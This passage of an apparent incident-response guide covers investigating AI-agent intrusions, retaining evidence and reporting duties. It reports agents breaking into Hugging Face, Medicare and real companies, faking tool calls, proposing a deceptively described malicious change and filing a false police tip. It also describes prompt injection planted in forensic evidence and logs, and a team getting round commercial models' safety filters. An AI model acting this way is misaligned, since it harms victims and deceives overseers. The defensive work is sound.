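An interrupted run can also leave work half done. The agent may have marked a bill as checked without saving the corrected amount, or sent a payment request without recording it. If it starts again, it may send the request twice. A clerk should compare the unfinished bills with the payment system's own records and close or reset each one before restarting the agent.

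## How can a team investigate thousands of machine actions, and can AI help?

The invoice case fits into ten log entries, which one analyst can read in minutes. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from the July intrusion. OpenAI later showed outside investigators about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' runs, often many millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, such as part of a word). Even if each transcript were only one million tokens long, one person reading full time would need more than 30 years to finish them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes the investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Like Hugging Face, it used language models for much of the reading.

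### From raw records to one timeline

Investigators first save the original records unaltered, then work on a copy. Each later step discards or changes some of the data, so every line of the finished timeline needs a pointer to an original record.

They then put the records into a common form, with one time zone and one name for each account. They may also have to reassemble fragments. METR received about 1.2 million entries from the shared service that the agents used as a message board. About 1.05 million of these were fragments of fewer than 6,000 files that the agents had posted in pieces. The whole collection came to a little over 70,000 messages and files.

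Investigators need to remove duplicates carefully. If the agent's log and the server's log both record a single run of a command, investigators should link the two records and count one action, but if the agent ran the command twice, they should count two actions. Repeated commands also helped Hugging Face's responders recognise an AI agent, so a program that deleted every repeat would destroy evidence.

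Similar actions can go into clusters. One method is to blank out the parts that vary, such as file names and addresses, and group commands whose remaining text and target match. Hugging Face ended up with about 6,280 clusters. At one minute per item, clustering would cut the reading from 293 hours to 105, which is still 13 working days for one person. Investigators therefore have to choose what to read first, and sorting by type helps. ControlPlane's *Agentic AI*, published by a security consultancy, gives these counts:

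| Type of action | Number |
|---|---|
| Staging (preparing tools and data) | 6,972 |
| Reconnaissance | 6,191 |
| Direct commands | 2,911 |
| Command and control (exchanges with the agents' outside channels) | 114 |
| Data theft | 56 |

Roughly 1,400 actions fall into none of these groups. An analyst could read all 56 thefts in an hour, but other thefts may be in the wrong group. If the analyst checked 300 random actions from the other groups and found no theft, up to about 175 thefts could still be undetected, at 95% confidence. An independent record is more useful than such a check. According to noze, network flow logs, which show how much data passed between machines, ruled out bulk copying from an internal database the agents had read.

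Investigators also need to establish what each exposed credential gave access to. ControlPlane reports that one stored secret at Hugging Face contained 136 keys. For each key, the case file should record where the agents found it, where they tried it, where it worked and what else it could open. The last item matters because the agents may have used a key on a system whose logs nobody collected.

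Most of the actions failed, so a timeline that mixed attempts with successes would exaggerate the damage. ControlPlane counts 84 failed attempts on the credential store and cluster keys alone. But an error code doesn't always mean that a request was denied. Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* reports that the agents sent destructive cloud requests only as dry runs, which test permission without changing anything. Amazon's cloud answers a permitted dry run with an error code, so a program that treated every error as a failure could overlook a dangerous credential. An apparent success may also be false. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had faked tool calls, apparently as small experiments, so a success should count as confirmed only if the receiving system also recorded it.

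The finished timeline should state how certain each event is and, separately, how certain its time is. METR's transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators looked for moments when an agent happened to see the real time and estimated the times of the steps in between. If an agent saw 12:00 at step 40 and 12:10 at step 50, the method puts step 45 at 12:05. METR tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The test favoured stretches with many known times.

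METR dates the agents' first code execution on a Hugging Face server to around 16:00 on 11 July, while OpenAI puts the first command at 17:24. One time may be wrong, or the two accounts may refer to different actions. A careful entry would keep both:

```
Event:              an agent first runs code on a Hugging Face server
Time:               11 July, 16:00 to 17:24 UTC (accounts differ)
Outcome:            succeeded
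Basis:              METR's transcripts; OpenAI's report
Certainty of event: high
Certainty of time:  low
```

### How Hugging Face used language models

Hugging Face's team matched the commands in the logs it had recovered from Modal with records from its own servers and API. It then ran language-model agents over the whole action log to analyse it. According to Hugging Face, this let the team rebuild the order of events, extract indicators of compromise (traces such as addresses that defenders can search for), list the affected credentials and separate real damage from decoy activity. The company says the work took hours instead of the usual days, but it is comparing this with typical investigations, not with a second team that did the same work by hand.

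The team first sent the logs to commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands. noze names the models as Claude Opus and Fable, and reports that the filters did not distinguish between analysing an attack and launching one. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). Running a compressed version on its own hardware also kept the attack data and stolen credentials inside the company.

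METR ran into similar filters while working at OpenAI, and could use the model properly only after OpenAI turned them off. Other teams can seek such access in advance. SC Media reports that OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing restrict the companies' strongest cyber models to approved users. SANS argues that a team should not rely on an exception process as its fallback and needs a model it has already tested. A tested local model is the safer plan because the team can also use it when the evidence is too sensitive to send to a provider.

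The local model, GLM-5.2, contributed most clearly to the search for stolen credentials. It worked out how the agents had encoded their traffic and recovered the key, which they had left scattered through their logs. A second scan found about four times as many secrets as the earlier text search. Hatagale describes the secrets as mostly signed identity tokens and platform tokens.

This kind of finding is easy to verify. Once the team has the method and the key, an ordinary program can decode the text again, and the system that issued a token can confirm that the token is genuine. Confirming that the second scan found everything is harder.

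Hugging Face did not state in its 16 July disclosure which of the model's findings people checked. Network flow logs and fingerprints of its published software, neither of which came from a language model, also support the company's conclusions about damage.

### Errors in METR's investigation

METR gives a fuller account of what went wrong. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of free computing credits. Their analysis agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators checked selected passages by hand but had to rely on the agents for much of the rest. They found several kinds of error:

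- One agent left out a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and nobody noticed for some time.
- Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.
- A search for deception missed the faked tool calls, which a later search for tampering found.
- An agent described a malicious change proposed to Hugging Face's code without making clear that its harmless-looking description was deceptive. A second agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first had overstated the problem.

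METR thinks a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but says people could not have done the work in the time available. A SOC in the same position would therefore have to use AI and catch as many errors as it could.

Tracing a random sample back to its source can reveal missing data. METR picked 100 messages and had an agent search the transcripts for the action that produced each one. It found the action for 93 and the likely author for another six. Similar tests on an earlier set of about 285 transcripts had shown that the set covered only around 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied a larger set, and the investigators learned only from that set that agents had successfully faked tool calls.

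To catch invented events, the SOC can require the model to cite a record number and an exact passage for each finding. A program can then check that the record exists and contains the passage. An invented event will usually fail this check, but a real passage may still not support the model's conclusion.

### When a correct answer is still a guess

*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured that problem in 64 cases from simulated banking agents. In each case, a language model had to find the earlier records that contained a given value, such as an account number, and say which of them the agent had cited. The agents cited their inputs by short labels such as "in-3", and a separate table linked each label to a record.

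Let H be the set of earlier records that contain the value, B the set of labels the agent cited, and m the table that turns a label into a record. The records that both contain the value and appear in the agent's citations are:

```
J = H ∩ { m(b) : b in B }
```

Without m, nobody can establish J unless H or B is empty. The researchers withheld the table in one condition, and in 28 cases the correct response was that the evidence was insufficient. Sonnet, one of the two models, found every record containing the value in all 64 cases. But it named a cited record in 26 of the 28 cases with insufficient evidence, and 22 of those unsupported answers were correct.

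An ordinary accuracy test would have counted the 22 lucky guesses as correct, but an investigator reading the same evidence could not have told them from the four wrong ones. Agreement from a second model wouldn't help, because both could make the same guess. Changing the style of the labels gave no consistent benefit, but supplying the table improved both models' supported answers, so the harness should save the table with the agent's records. A conventional program answered these narrow questions correctly from the same evidence, so a SOC doesn't need a language model for them.

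A second model family is more useful for questions of interpretation. GPT-5.6 Sol analysed an incident in which about 5% of the agents also ran on Sol. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but could not rule them out, and found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. A model from another developer may not share that habit. Where the two models disagree, a person should read the original record.

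### What benchmarks and Elastic's figures measure

Benchmarks test models on incidents with known answers. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) contains 7,542 questions about 57 tables of logs from a test company on Microsoft's cloud. To answer one, a model has to follow a chain of evidence through several tables. The best model scored 0.606 out of 1 in mid-2025, but today's models are much stronger. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested 11 models on incident analysis and alert triage, and concluded in March that their reasoning and reliability still needed to improve. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) covers a wider range of logs and tasks.

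All of these tests give the model a question, but in a real incident someone first has to realise that a question needs asking, as METR's team did when it searched specifically for tampering.

Elastic, which sells the software involved, reports that AI agents have cut its own security team's work on an alert from 30 minutes to under three. The system first runs ordinary database queries, because these use few resources and give the same answer each time. For an alert about a network address, up to 16 queries check whether the address belongs to known company equipment, and the system closes the alert if any query finds a match. It adds information from more than 20 data sources to the remaining alerts. A language model then labels each one a true or false positive, with high or low confidence. The system closes high-confidence false positives automatically, and other agents investigate the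 rest before an analyst sees them.

The three-minute figure measures only speed, and a fast system can still close an alert about a real attack. Queries can also be predictably wrong. For example, an injected agent such as the invoice agent works from its usual server, so a check for familiar addresses would make its activity look safe. A SOC that copies this design should exempt alerts about powerful agents from automatic closure and have analysts regularly review a random sample of closed alerts.

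### Text in the evidence that misleads the model

In an investigation, the attacker may have written much of what the model reads. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, planted text on a device that investigators would later seize. When a model-assisted system analysed the device, the text changed a reported conclusion in one demonstration. In another, it made the system write a file of the attacker's choosing to the analyst's computer. In a third, it made the system contact an outside address, which could warn a suspect that an investigation is under way.

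The damage depends on what the model can do. Read-only tools and a blocked network connection would prevent the second and third attacks, but the model could still reach a false conclusion. Many defences look for instructions, so they could miss a false statement, such as an intruder's note that IT had approved a maintenance job. Such claims don't always work. In one study that Breitinger and colleagues cite, comments claiming that code had passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models. Investigators should still check any claim that excuses an action against a source the intruder couldn't edit, such as the company's change calendar.

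Logs give attackers an easy way to reach the model. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) notes that servers log hostile requests by design, so an attacker can include a line in a request telling the SOC's assistant to mark it as benign. The study tested GPT-4o mini, now an old model, on classifying logs, summarising them and recommending fixes. It compared the assistant without defences to the same assistant with a structured prompt, cleaned log fields or a restricted set of answers. Restricting the answers can stop a model from issuing an unexpected command, but it may not stop this attack, because "benign" will normally be a permitted answer.

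The text may also influence a model even if no attacker intended it to. The July agents sent one another thousands of requests and assignments, and METR worried that reading them might make its own analysis agents more likely to side with the agents under investigation.

Human review is the main safeguard against a false conclusion, but people tend to check an automated answer less carefully than their own work. Breitinger and colleagues call this automation bias, though they did not measure it in examiners. A SOC can reduce the risk by having a person look up a few key facts in the original records before reading the model's conclusions. These include the first entry, each credential that worked, each transfer of data and the last action. The reviewer should see the text exactly as the model received it, because a model can read white text on a white page that a person would miss.

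### Why rerunning an agent cannot prove what happened

An analyst who asks a model the same question twice may get two different answers. The case file should therefore include the model version, the prompt, the records supplied and the full response. For an important finding, the team should also save a database query or a short program that reproduces the result without the model.

Rerunning the agent under investigation is harder. OpenAI deactivated the research model behind about 95% of the July agents, so METR could not question it. Even with the model, a team would have to recreate about 1,200 agents exchanging messages and a Hugging Face network whose flaws no longer exist. The team could replay the original tool results only until the agent made a call it did not make the first time, because that call would have no saved result.

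Yun and colleagues ran into this problem on a small scale. They set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero and fixed the random seed where the provider allowed it. They note that neither setting guarantees identical output from a hosted model. They then tested whether removing a piece of text would prevent one recorded incident. The incident did not recur in two runs with the text or in two runs without it, so they learned nothing about the text's effect.

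Even a successful rerun leaves room for other causes. Suppose that, in tests of the invoice agent, the hidden email leads to the share in 30% of runs, and an ordinary disputed bill also leads to it in 30%. Bayes' rule shows how far these tests should shift the analyst's view:

```
new odds = old odds × (0.30 / 0.30) = old odds
```

The tests don't change the odds between the two explanations. Even tests that strongly favoured the email explanation would be relevant only if the agent had read the email before sharing the file. The analyst can establish that only from the original run's record.

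## How long does evidence last, what do outside companies hold, and who must be told?

The record of the invoice agent's original run may be deleted before someone needs it. The company sets the retention period for its own logs, but vendors set it for the logs they hold. In two incidents disclosed in 2026, the affected organisation heard nothing from the AI developer for more than 80 days.

### Which company holds which evidence

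| Holder | Typical records | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Harness, identity and endpoint logs | Run 5521 and the email as the agent received it |
| Model provider | Requests made with each key, some stored text, abuse warnings | Requests that the harness sent to the model |
| Cloud platform | Key releases, server changes, network traffic | The release of key 4c1f to the server |
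| SaaS vendor | Shares, downloads, connection details | Where the person who downloaded the file connected from |
| Evaluation partner (a firm that tests models for a developer) | Test settings, network logs, transcripts | None |

The Coalition for Secure AI makes providers responsible for a model's robustness and the infrastructure it runs on. It leaves prompts, filtering and incident detection to customers, so customers have to detect incidents partly from records that other companies hold.

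Even a model developer may depend on evidence held by another company. In May 2026 Google's Gemini broke into three real companies during a test that the security firm Irregular was running. Irregular had given its fictional target a name that matched a real internet domain, and some test environments had internet access by mistake (Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026)). Google learned of the break-ins from Irregular at the end of July, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL's Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*.

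Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) likewise traces three incidents to a misconfiguration in an outside firm's test environment. Partners must now meet Anthropic's requirements before they run pre-release models without safeguards, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Any developer's requirements should include keeping network logs and handing them over on request.

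### What a model provider keeps

A customer needs the provider's records most when its own harness logged too little, or when a thief used its key from another machine. According to their 2025 documentation, OpenAI kept API prompts and responses for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and Google kept those from the Gemini API for 55 days. Anthropic normally deleted API text within 30 days, but could keep text it had flagged as breaking its usage policy for up to two years. Providers revise these terms, so the inventory entry for each agent should include the current period and the date someone last checked it.

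Under a zero-retention agreement, the provider does not store prompts and responses after answering a request. Billing and account records usually remain. They might show that a key made 400 requests on one night, but not what the requests contained. Features that must store data, such as uploaded files and saved conversations, may fall outside the agreement. Zero retention is a sensible choice for confidential work if the customer's harness keeps the text. If neither company keeps it, nobody can recover the hidden paragraph from the AI records.

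Under Anthropic's contract for schools, customers keep their rights to their inputs and own the outputs. Those rights don't guarantee that an investigator can get a copy after the provider has deleted both.

In an emergency, a customer's access to evidence depends on the contract and on what still exists. An administrator can export whatever the product's console offers, but the customer has to ask the provider for anything else. The first request should be to suspend deletion for the account. The customer can then ask for the times and network addresses of requests made with the key, any stored text, and any abuse warnings. The provider will want proof of who is asking, so the contact named in the playbook should already have authority over the account.

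Finding the right records can also take a provider a long time. Anthropic (2026) first ran an automated search of roughly 141,000 transcripts from cyber evaluations and reported three incidents on 30 July. The search missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Anthropic found that set in August while preparing material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. According to The Next Web's headline, the wider search covered 481 million transcripts.

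### How late the news arrived in 2026

Mitiga's chief operating officer warns in a TechRadar column that, with typical 90-day retention, evidence can disappear before the victim hears anything. The column cites delays of 72 days for a false police tip from an Anthropic model, 84 days for OpenAI's breach in Australia, and roughly four months for Google, though these figures measure different things.

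Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the police tip on 18 July, while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it claimed to have seen someone who matched the description. The page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The model's instructions prohibited logging in and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

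The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports the police department's account of what Anthropic told it. By that account, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it.

In Australia, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August and emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. Where the delay is given as 84 days, the count probably runs from the US date of the breach, 18 June, to the Australian date of the email.

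OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 a.m. in an inbox for security tips from the public. The agency's security operations centre worked around the clock, but staff checked this inbox only once a day. The security team saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

Google publicly confirmed the May break-ins on 18 September, four months later, and only after The Wall Street Journal asked. Google said it made sure the three companies knew but gave no date, so they could have learned much sooner.

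The next table compares each case with a log that deletes entries after 90 days.

| Incident | Days until the developer knew | Days until the victim heard | Days left in a 90-day log |
|---|---|---|---|
| False police tip, 18 July (Anthropic) | 72 | 81 | 9 |
| Medicare portal, 19 June (OpenAI) | 54 or fewer | 83 | 7 |
| Three companies, May (Google) | About 60 to 90 | Date not public | Unknown |
| Security test, January (Anthropic) | At least 182 | Later still | None |

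Mitiga's warning is sound, although a 90-day log would have survived in both cases with complete dates. At Services Australia, the first entries in such a log would have had only two days left when the team confirmed the vulnerability. They would have been gone by day 92, when the prime minister's office heard of the breach, and the government didn't announce a forensic investigation until day 97. With 30-day retention, the logs would have lost their first entries in all four cases before the developer knew.

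Services Australia needed its own portal logs from June to check what OpenAI told it. OpenAI said in the email that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records or credentials, but that the model had read parts of program files and created a small test file on the server. The logs could also show whether anyone else had used the same flaw.

The 2026 delays suggest a retention period for logs that a victim would need:

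```
longest time to discovery (1 January to 31 August)    242 days
from discovery to notice (at least, in Australia)      29 days
reading and confirming the notice                       5 days
looking back before the first known action             30 days
total                                                 306 days
```

A one-year retention period would cover this with about two months to spare. The estimate includes only incidents that someone eventually found, and undiscovered ones may already be older. Developers also started looking late. According to a letter from US Rep. Casar's office (2026), Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Delays may shorten now that laboratories monitor their tests more closely, but a company can't rely on that when it sets its retention period.

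### What it costs to keep everything

BeyondTrust's four-week count of 1.28 million requested commands, from about 132,000 prompts, gives a realistic volume for a large user of coding agents. Suppose each command is one tool call with a 4-kilobyte record, enough for the identifiers, the arguments and the outcome. Suppose also that the model's context averages 400 kilobytes, or about 100,000 tokens of English text:

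```
a record of every call:     1,280,000 × 4 KB    =   5.12 GB
the context at every call:  1,280,000 × 400 KB  = 512 GB
one context per prompt:       132,000 × 400 KB  =  52.8 GB
```

The third option keeps almost as much information as the second, because the context at step ten normally repeats steps one to nine. The harness can save the context once, when it finishes each prompt. If it shortens the context before then, it should also save the text it is about to drop.

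Keeping the full context of every call for a year would take about 6.7 terabytes. Many companies could afford that much ordinary storage outside the SIEM. Keeping one context per prompt for 90 days and the call records for a year takes about 236 gigabytes, or 3.5% as much. A tiered scheme could look like this:

| Record | How long to keep it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Call metadata, sign-ins and receiving-system logs | One year | A notice may arrive months after the event |
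| Prompts, retrieved documents and tool results | 90 days | The text explains causes but is the most sensitive part |
| The source of anything saved to an agent's memory | As long as the note exists, plus 90 days | An old note can cause a new incident |
| Everything connected with an alert or an outside notice | Until the case and any legal hold end | Normal deletion would remove it |

The shorter period for text is easier to accept because the long delays in 2026 mostly affected organisations that weren't running the agent. Those organisations had no prompts to keep and needed records of requests, sign-ins and file access. A web server's request log may be the only trace of a visit like those described in Anthropic's October report. In one, a model took working access tokens from the settings file of a local government's property map and queried the map's server directly.

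The call metadata kept for a year should not include free text from the arguments, since that text may be as sensitive as a prompt. The harness can keep a fingerprint of each deleted document instead. If a supplier later sends the company the hostile email, the analyst can compute its fingerprint and find every run that read it. Someone could work out a short, predictable text from an ordinary fingerprint by trying likely values, so the harness should mix a secret key into the calculation. The fingerprints will not match if the two copies differ by even one character.

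Preservation has to be automatic because deletion is. When an alert reaches severity 2, the SIEM can copy the run, its inputs and the matching entries from other systems into the evidence store. An outside notice should trigger the same copying before anyone checks whether it is right. In the Australian case, that would have preserved the logs on day 84 instead of day 88.

### Why not keep every prompt for a year?

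There is a good argument for keeping the text of runs longer than 90 days. Nobody knows in advance which run will matter, so if the company deletes the text after 90 days, it will never be able to explain some older incidents.

One argument against keeping prompts for a long time is the privacy of the employees who write them. They ask chat assistants about illnesses, disputes with managers and drafts they would never send. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose, and requires companies to delete or anonymise it when that purpose ends. A possible future need is a weak purpose for keeping everyone's conversations for a year. In Germany, a works council also has a say when an employer introduces a system that can monitor staff.

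A large text store is also a valuable target. It would contain price lists from the file store, bank details from the mailbox and customer data from the sales system, all behind one set of permissions, so an intruder could copy them without breaking into each system. Keeping 90 days of text instead of a year's would reduce the amount exposed to about a quarter.

A company can set retention periods according to risk. Keeping 90 days of full text is justified for an agent that can pay, share or delete, since its mistakes can cause harm and much of the text comes from business documents. For a chat assistant that only answers questions, metadata and perhaps 30 days of text may be enough. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends setting retention goals when designing the system. Employees should also know what the company records and when an investigator may read it.

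### Redaction, access and legal hold

Redaction removes sensitive details before storage. The harness can strip out passwords and access keys, and replace personal names with codes while a different team holds the list that matches codes to names. A rule that removes every email address would delete r.holm@billing-help.example, the most useful clue in the invoice case. Automatic redaction also misses some sensitive details, such as an illness that an employee describes without naming it, so the store needs strict access controls as well.

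Besides limiting the text to analysts with a named case, the company can require a second person's approval and let access expire after a few days. Someone outside the SOC should review the log of which records people opened.

A legal hold is an instruction to stop deleting records that a company may need for a lawsuit or an investigation. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA calls for developers to preserve reasoning traces and rejected tool calls. Lawyers writing in National Law Review advise reconciling such requests with deletion schedules and privacy duties before an incident. A narrow hold makes this easier:

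```
Hold:     case 1147, placed 17 November 2026, 09:40
Covers:   run 5521, email 30418, file 2207, key 4c1f
Period:   from 18 October onwards
Vendors:  asked the file store and the model provider to keep
          matching records; both requests confirmed in writing
Review:   legal team, every 90 days
```

An order to "keep all AI logs" would suspend deletion for thousands of employees who have nothing to do with the case.

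Someone else's lawsuit can also change what a provider keeps. In 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve output it would otherwise have deleted. The order did not affect API customers with zero-retention agreements.

The same lawyers point out that the guidance does not cover legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers out of court. They suggest running investigations and after-action reports under counsel's direction where appropriate. A company should decide early whether to do this, because an analyst may write the most candid notes in the first hour.

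### Reporting duties by trigger and deadline

The breach rules below apply whether the intruder was a person or an AI agent. The GDPR also covers accidental breaches, so an agent that emails customer records to the wrong address can cause a personal data breach without any attacker.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU) | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Regulator: 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible. People affected: without undue delay if the risk is high |
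| NIS2 (EU, essential and important sectors) | A significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month later |
| DORA (EU, financial firms) | A major technology incident | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU, makers of digital products) | An actively exploited flaw or severe incident affecting a product's security | Early warning in 24 hours and notification in 72 hours, from 11 September 2026 |
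| AI Act (EU, providers of high-risk systems) | A serious incident, such as grave harm to health | Usually 15 days, and as little as 2 for the most serious cases |
| SEC rules (US, listed companies) | The company decides that a cybersecurity incident is material to investors | Four business days after that decision |
| HIPAA (US, health data) | A breach of unsecured health information | People affected: without unreasonable delay, at most 60 days after discovery |
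| State breach laws (US) | Exposure of residents' personal information | Varies; California allows 30 days after discovery |
| CIRCIA (US, critical infrastructure) | A substantial cyber incident or a ransom payment | 72 hours for an incident, 24 hours for a payment, once CISA's final rule takes effect |

Several of these entries need checking with counsel before a company relies on them in December 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline for reporting breaches to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches. It also proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which were due in August 2026. CISA had delayed its rule under CIRCIA into 2026. NIS2 works through national laws, so the details differ between countries.

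The deadlines run from awareness, discovery or a decision, so leaving a notice unread is risky. If a European company had received OpenAI's email when Services Australia did, and had treated its arrival as the start of the clock, a 24-hour warning would have been overdue before anyone opened the message. The 72-hour deadline would have passed on Sunday, two days before the team confirmed the flaw. The company might argue that it became aware only when it read the email, but a regulator could ask why nobody had looked. Under HIPAA, a breach counts as discovered once reasonable diligence would have revealed it.

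In the invoice case, the leaked price list contains no personal data, so the GDPR probably requires no report. The supplier contracts may still require the company to tell suppliers whose prices it exposed. The GDPR could require a report if an intruder had used key 4c1f, which opens a mailbox containing bank details, some of them belonging to self-employed people. The file and mailbox logs might show that nobody read those details. Without the logs, the company would have to judge the risk from what the intruder could have seen, and might have to report a breach that never happened. The GDPR also requires companies to document breaches they don't report.

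Breach laws are a poor fit for some AI incidents. The false murder tip exposed no data, and the police found no unauthorised access to their systems. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) notes that Pennsylvania makes it a crime to knowingly give police a false report, but that the law refers to "a person".

Notification rules leave another gap when an outside laboratory's agent breaks in. Under the GDPR, a vendor that processes personal data for a customer must report a breach to that customer without undue delay. That duty doesn't cover a laboratory with no such relationship to the victim. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to report certain critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the report goes to the state rather than to the victim.

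US officials have tried to close this gap. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the administration said on 9 October that it now required AI companies to notify affected parties. A Federal Trade Commission spokesman called immediate disclosure "not optional". As reported, neither statement cites a statute or gives a deadline in hours. A week later the agencies published their ten practices, which include, as voluntary steps, notifying affected parties and sharing timelines and transcripts with their responders. A victim may not be able to enforce either the requirement or the practices.

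Developers reasonably worry about very short deadlines. In slides published as NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned against timelines that leave no room for thorough analysis. It also cautioned that a reporting mandate can't replace the ability to respond. Staged reports, like those under NIS2, largely address the concern about deadlines. In August, OpenAI could have sent Services Australia two sentences asking it to preserve the portal's logs from 19 June, and sent the full analysis later.

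### Contract terms for notice, transcripts and a contact

National Law Review advises companies to review the notice, cooperation, confidentiality and indemnity terms in their contracts with model developers. The notice term should cover suspected incidents as well as confirmed ones, and actions that nobody instructed as well as attacks. One possible wording is:

```
The provider will telephone and email the customer's security
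contact within 24 hours of having reason to believe that a
model or agent under its control, or an intruder in its
systems, accessed or changed the customer's systems or data
without authority. The first notice will give the accounts,
systems and times known so far.
```

The first notice is due within 24 hours, but the provider doesn't have to finish its investigation before sending it. Because the threshold is "reason to believe", the 24 hours can start before there is a formal finding.

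A separate contract term should require the provider to supply the relevant transcripts, tool calls and results within, say, 48 hours of a request, with times in UTC and the identifiers that appear in the customer's own logs. The provider would remove other customers' data and state where it had done so. It should also suspend deletion when asked, and the contract should specify what remains available under zero retention. The confidentiality clause needs an exception for outside investigators, insurers and regulators, because otherwise the customer may be unable to show them the transcripts.

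The provider should place the same duties on its subcontractors and evaluation partners, as Google's wait for news from Irregular shows. A small customer may not be able to negotiate any of this with a large provider, but it can compare the standard terms before buying, keep its own log of the text and avoid giving the agent access whose misuse the customer could not investigate.

Both companies need a contact role with a telephone number that someone answers at night, since a named employee may leave. Anthropic publishes an email address where users can report safety problems. This is useful for reporting a suspicious answer, but it is a poor substitute for an emergency line when a stolen key is in use.

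The developer of an intruding AI system may have no contract with the company, so the company also has to be easy to contact. It can publish a security contact on its website, including in security.txt, a standard file where researchers look for one. Services Australia's *Report a cyber security system risk* tells outsiders what to include in a report and not to test the agency's systems. A page like this could add an urgent route for reporting an intrusion that has already happened. Messages on that route should page the on-call analyst, who can preserve the logs at once and then verify the sender by calling a number obtained independently. This check is needed because an attacker could forge a notice from an AI laboratory to trick the company into handing over its logs.

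## How can a team test whether it is ready?

Even a company with a year of logs, good contracts and a written playbook can discover during an incident that nobody can open the right log or that a revoked key still works. A team can look for such faults with three increasingly realistic tests. The first is a discussion exercise. The second is a reconstruction test, in which analysts explain a harmless agent run from logs alone. The third is a live drill, in which they revoke an agent's credentials and restore its service.

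### A discussion exercise

In a discussion exercise, or tabletop exercise, participants take roles and describe what they would do. A facilitator develops the story with injects, which are prepared messages containing new information, such as a call from a journalist.

In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, designed an incident response exercise with a law firm. The US National Defense University ran it in September 2023 (Brennan, Sutherlin and colleagues, 2025, *Finding Deepfakes*). Participants played an incident response team at an intelligence agency, with seven roles ranging from data scientist to deputy director. The agency's analysts had used an AI tool to judge whether a politically explosive video was genuine, and a report then alleged that the tool was unreliable. As new developments in the scenario raised the prospect of a Chinese invasion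 of Taiwan, the group went ahead with its assessment of the video, and that assessment proved wrong.

One participant thought the group decided slowly because its members came from different classes and didn't know one another. A SOC should therefore run its tests with the people who would handle a real incident. Saul recommends including machine learning engineers and business owners.

The fictional incident had no attacker, which is realistic for AI failures. Brennen (2026) reports in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* that 95% of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 were unintentional, though that sample predates today's agents. Brennen also recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks. A SOC could test this with an inject in which the invoice agent has been off for three days,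 nobody knows the cause, and the clerks are falling behind. The accounts payable team then has to explain how it would manage for another three weeks.

Software can take over some of the facilitator's work. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (Vykopal, Čeleda and Horák, 2026) describes 25 exercises with 743 participants, run on an open-source platform that delivers injects and records participants' actions. Those records would let a SOC measure how long each decision took. However, a discussion can't show whether a step works, because a participant can answer "we would revoke the key" without knowing where the key is.

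### A reconstruction test with planted facts

Saul also recommends having analysts pull the evidence for a simulated scenario. The test below adds known answers so the team can tell a correct finding from one that is merely plausible. It uses the invoice agent, disconnected from the payment system, and two dummy bills, T-17 and T-18.

A test lead from outside the investigating team prepares it:

1. Save copies of both bills, put a dummy contract with 45-day payment terms in the supplier's folder, and lock T-18 against changes.
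2. Have a clerk ask the company's help-desk agent to bring both bills into line with the contract. The help-desk agent passes the job to the invoice agent.
3. Let the invoice agent read the contract with a token for svc-invoice and edit the bills with a token that the clerk delegated.
4. After the run, replace the contract with a version that has 60-day terms, and copy the bills again.
5. Withhold the key vault's log for that day.

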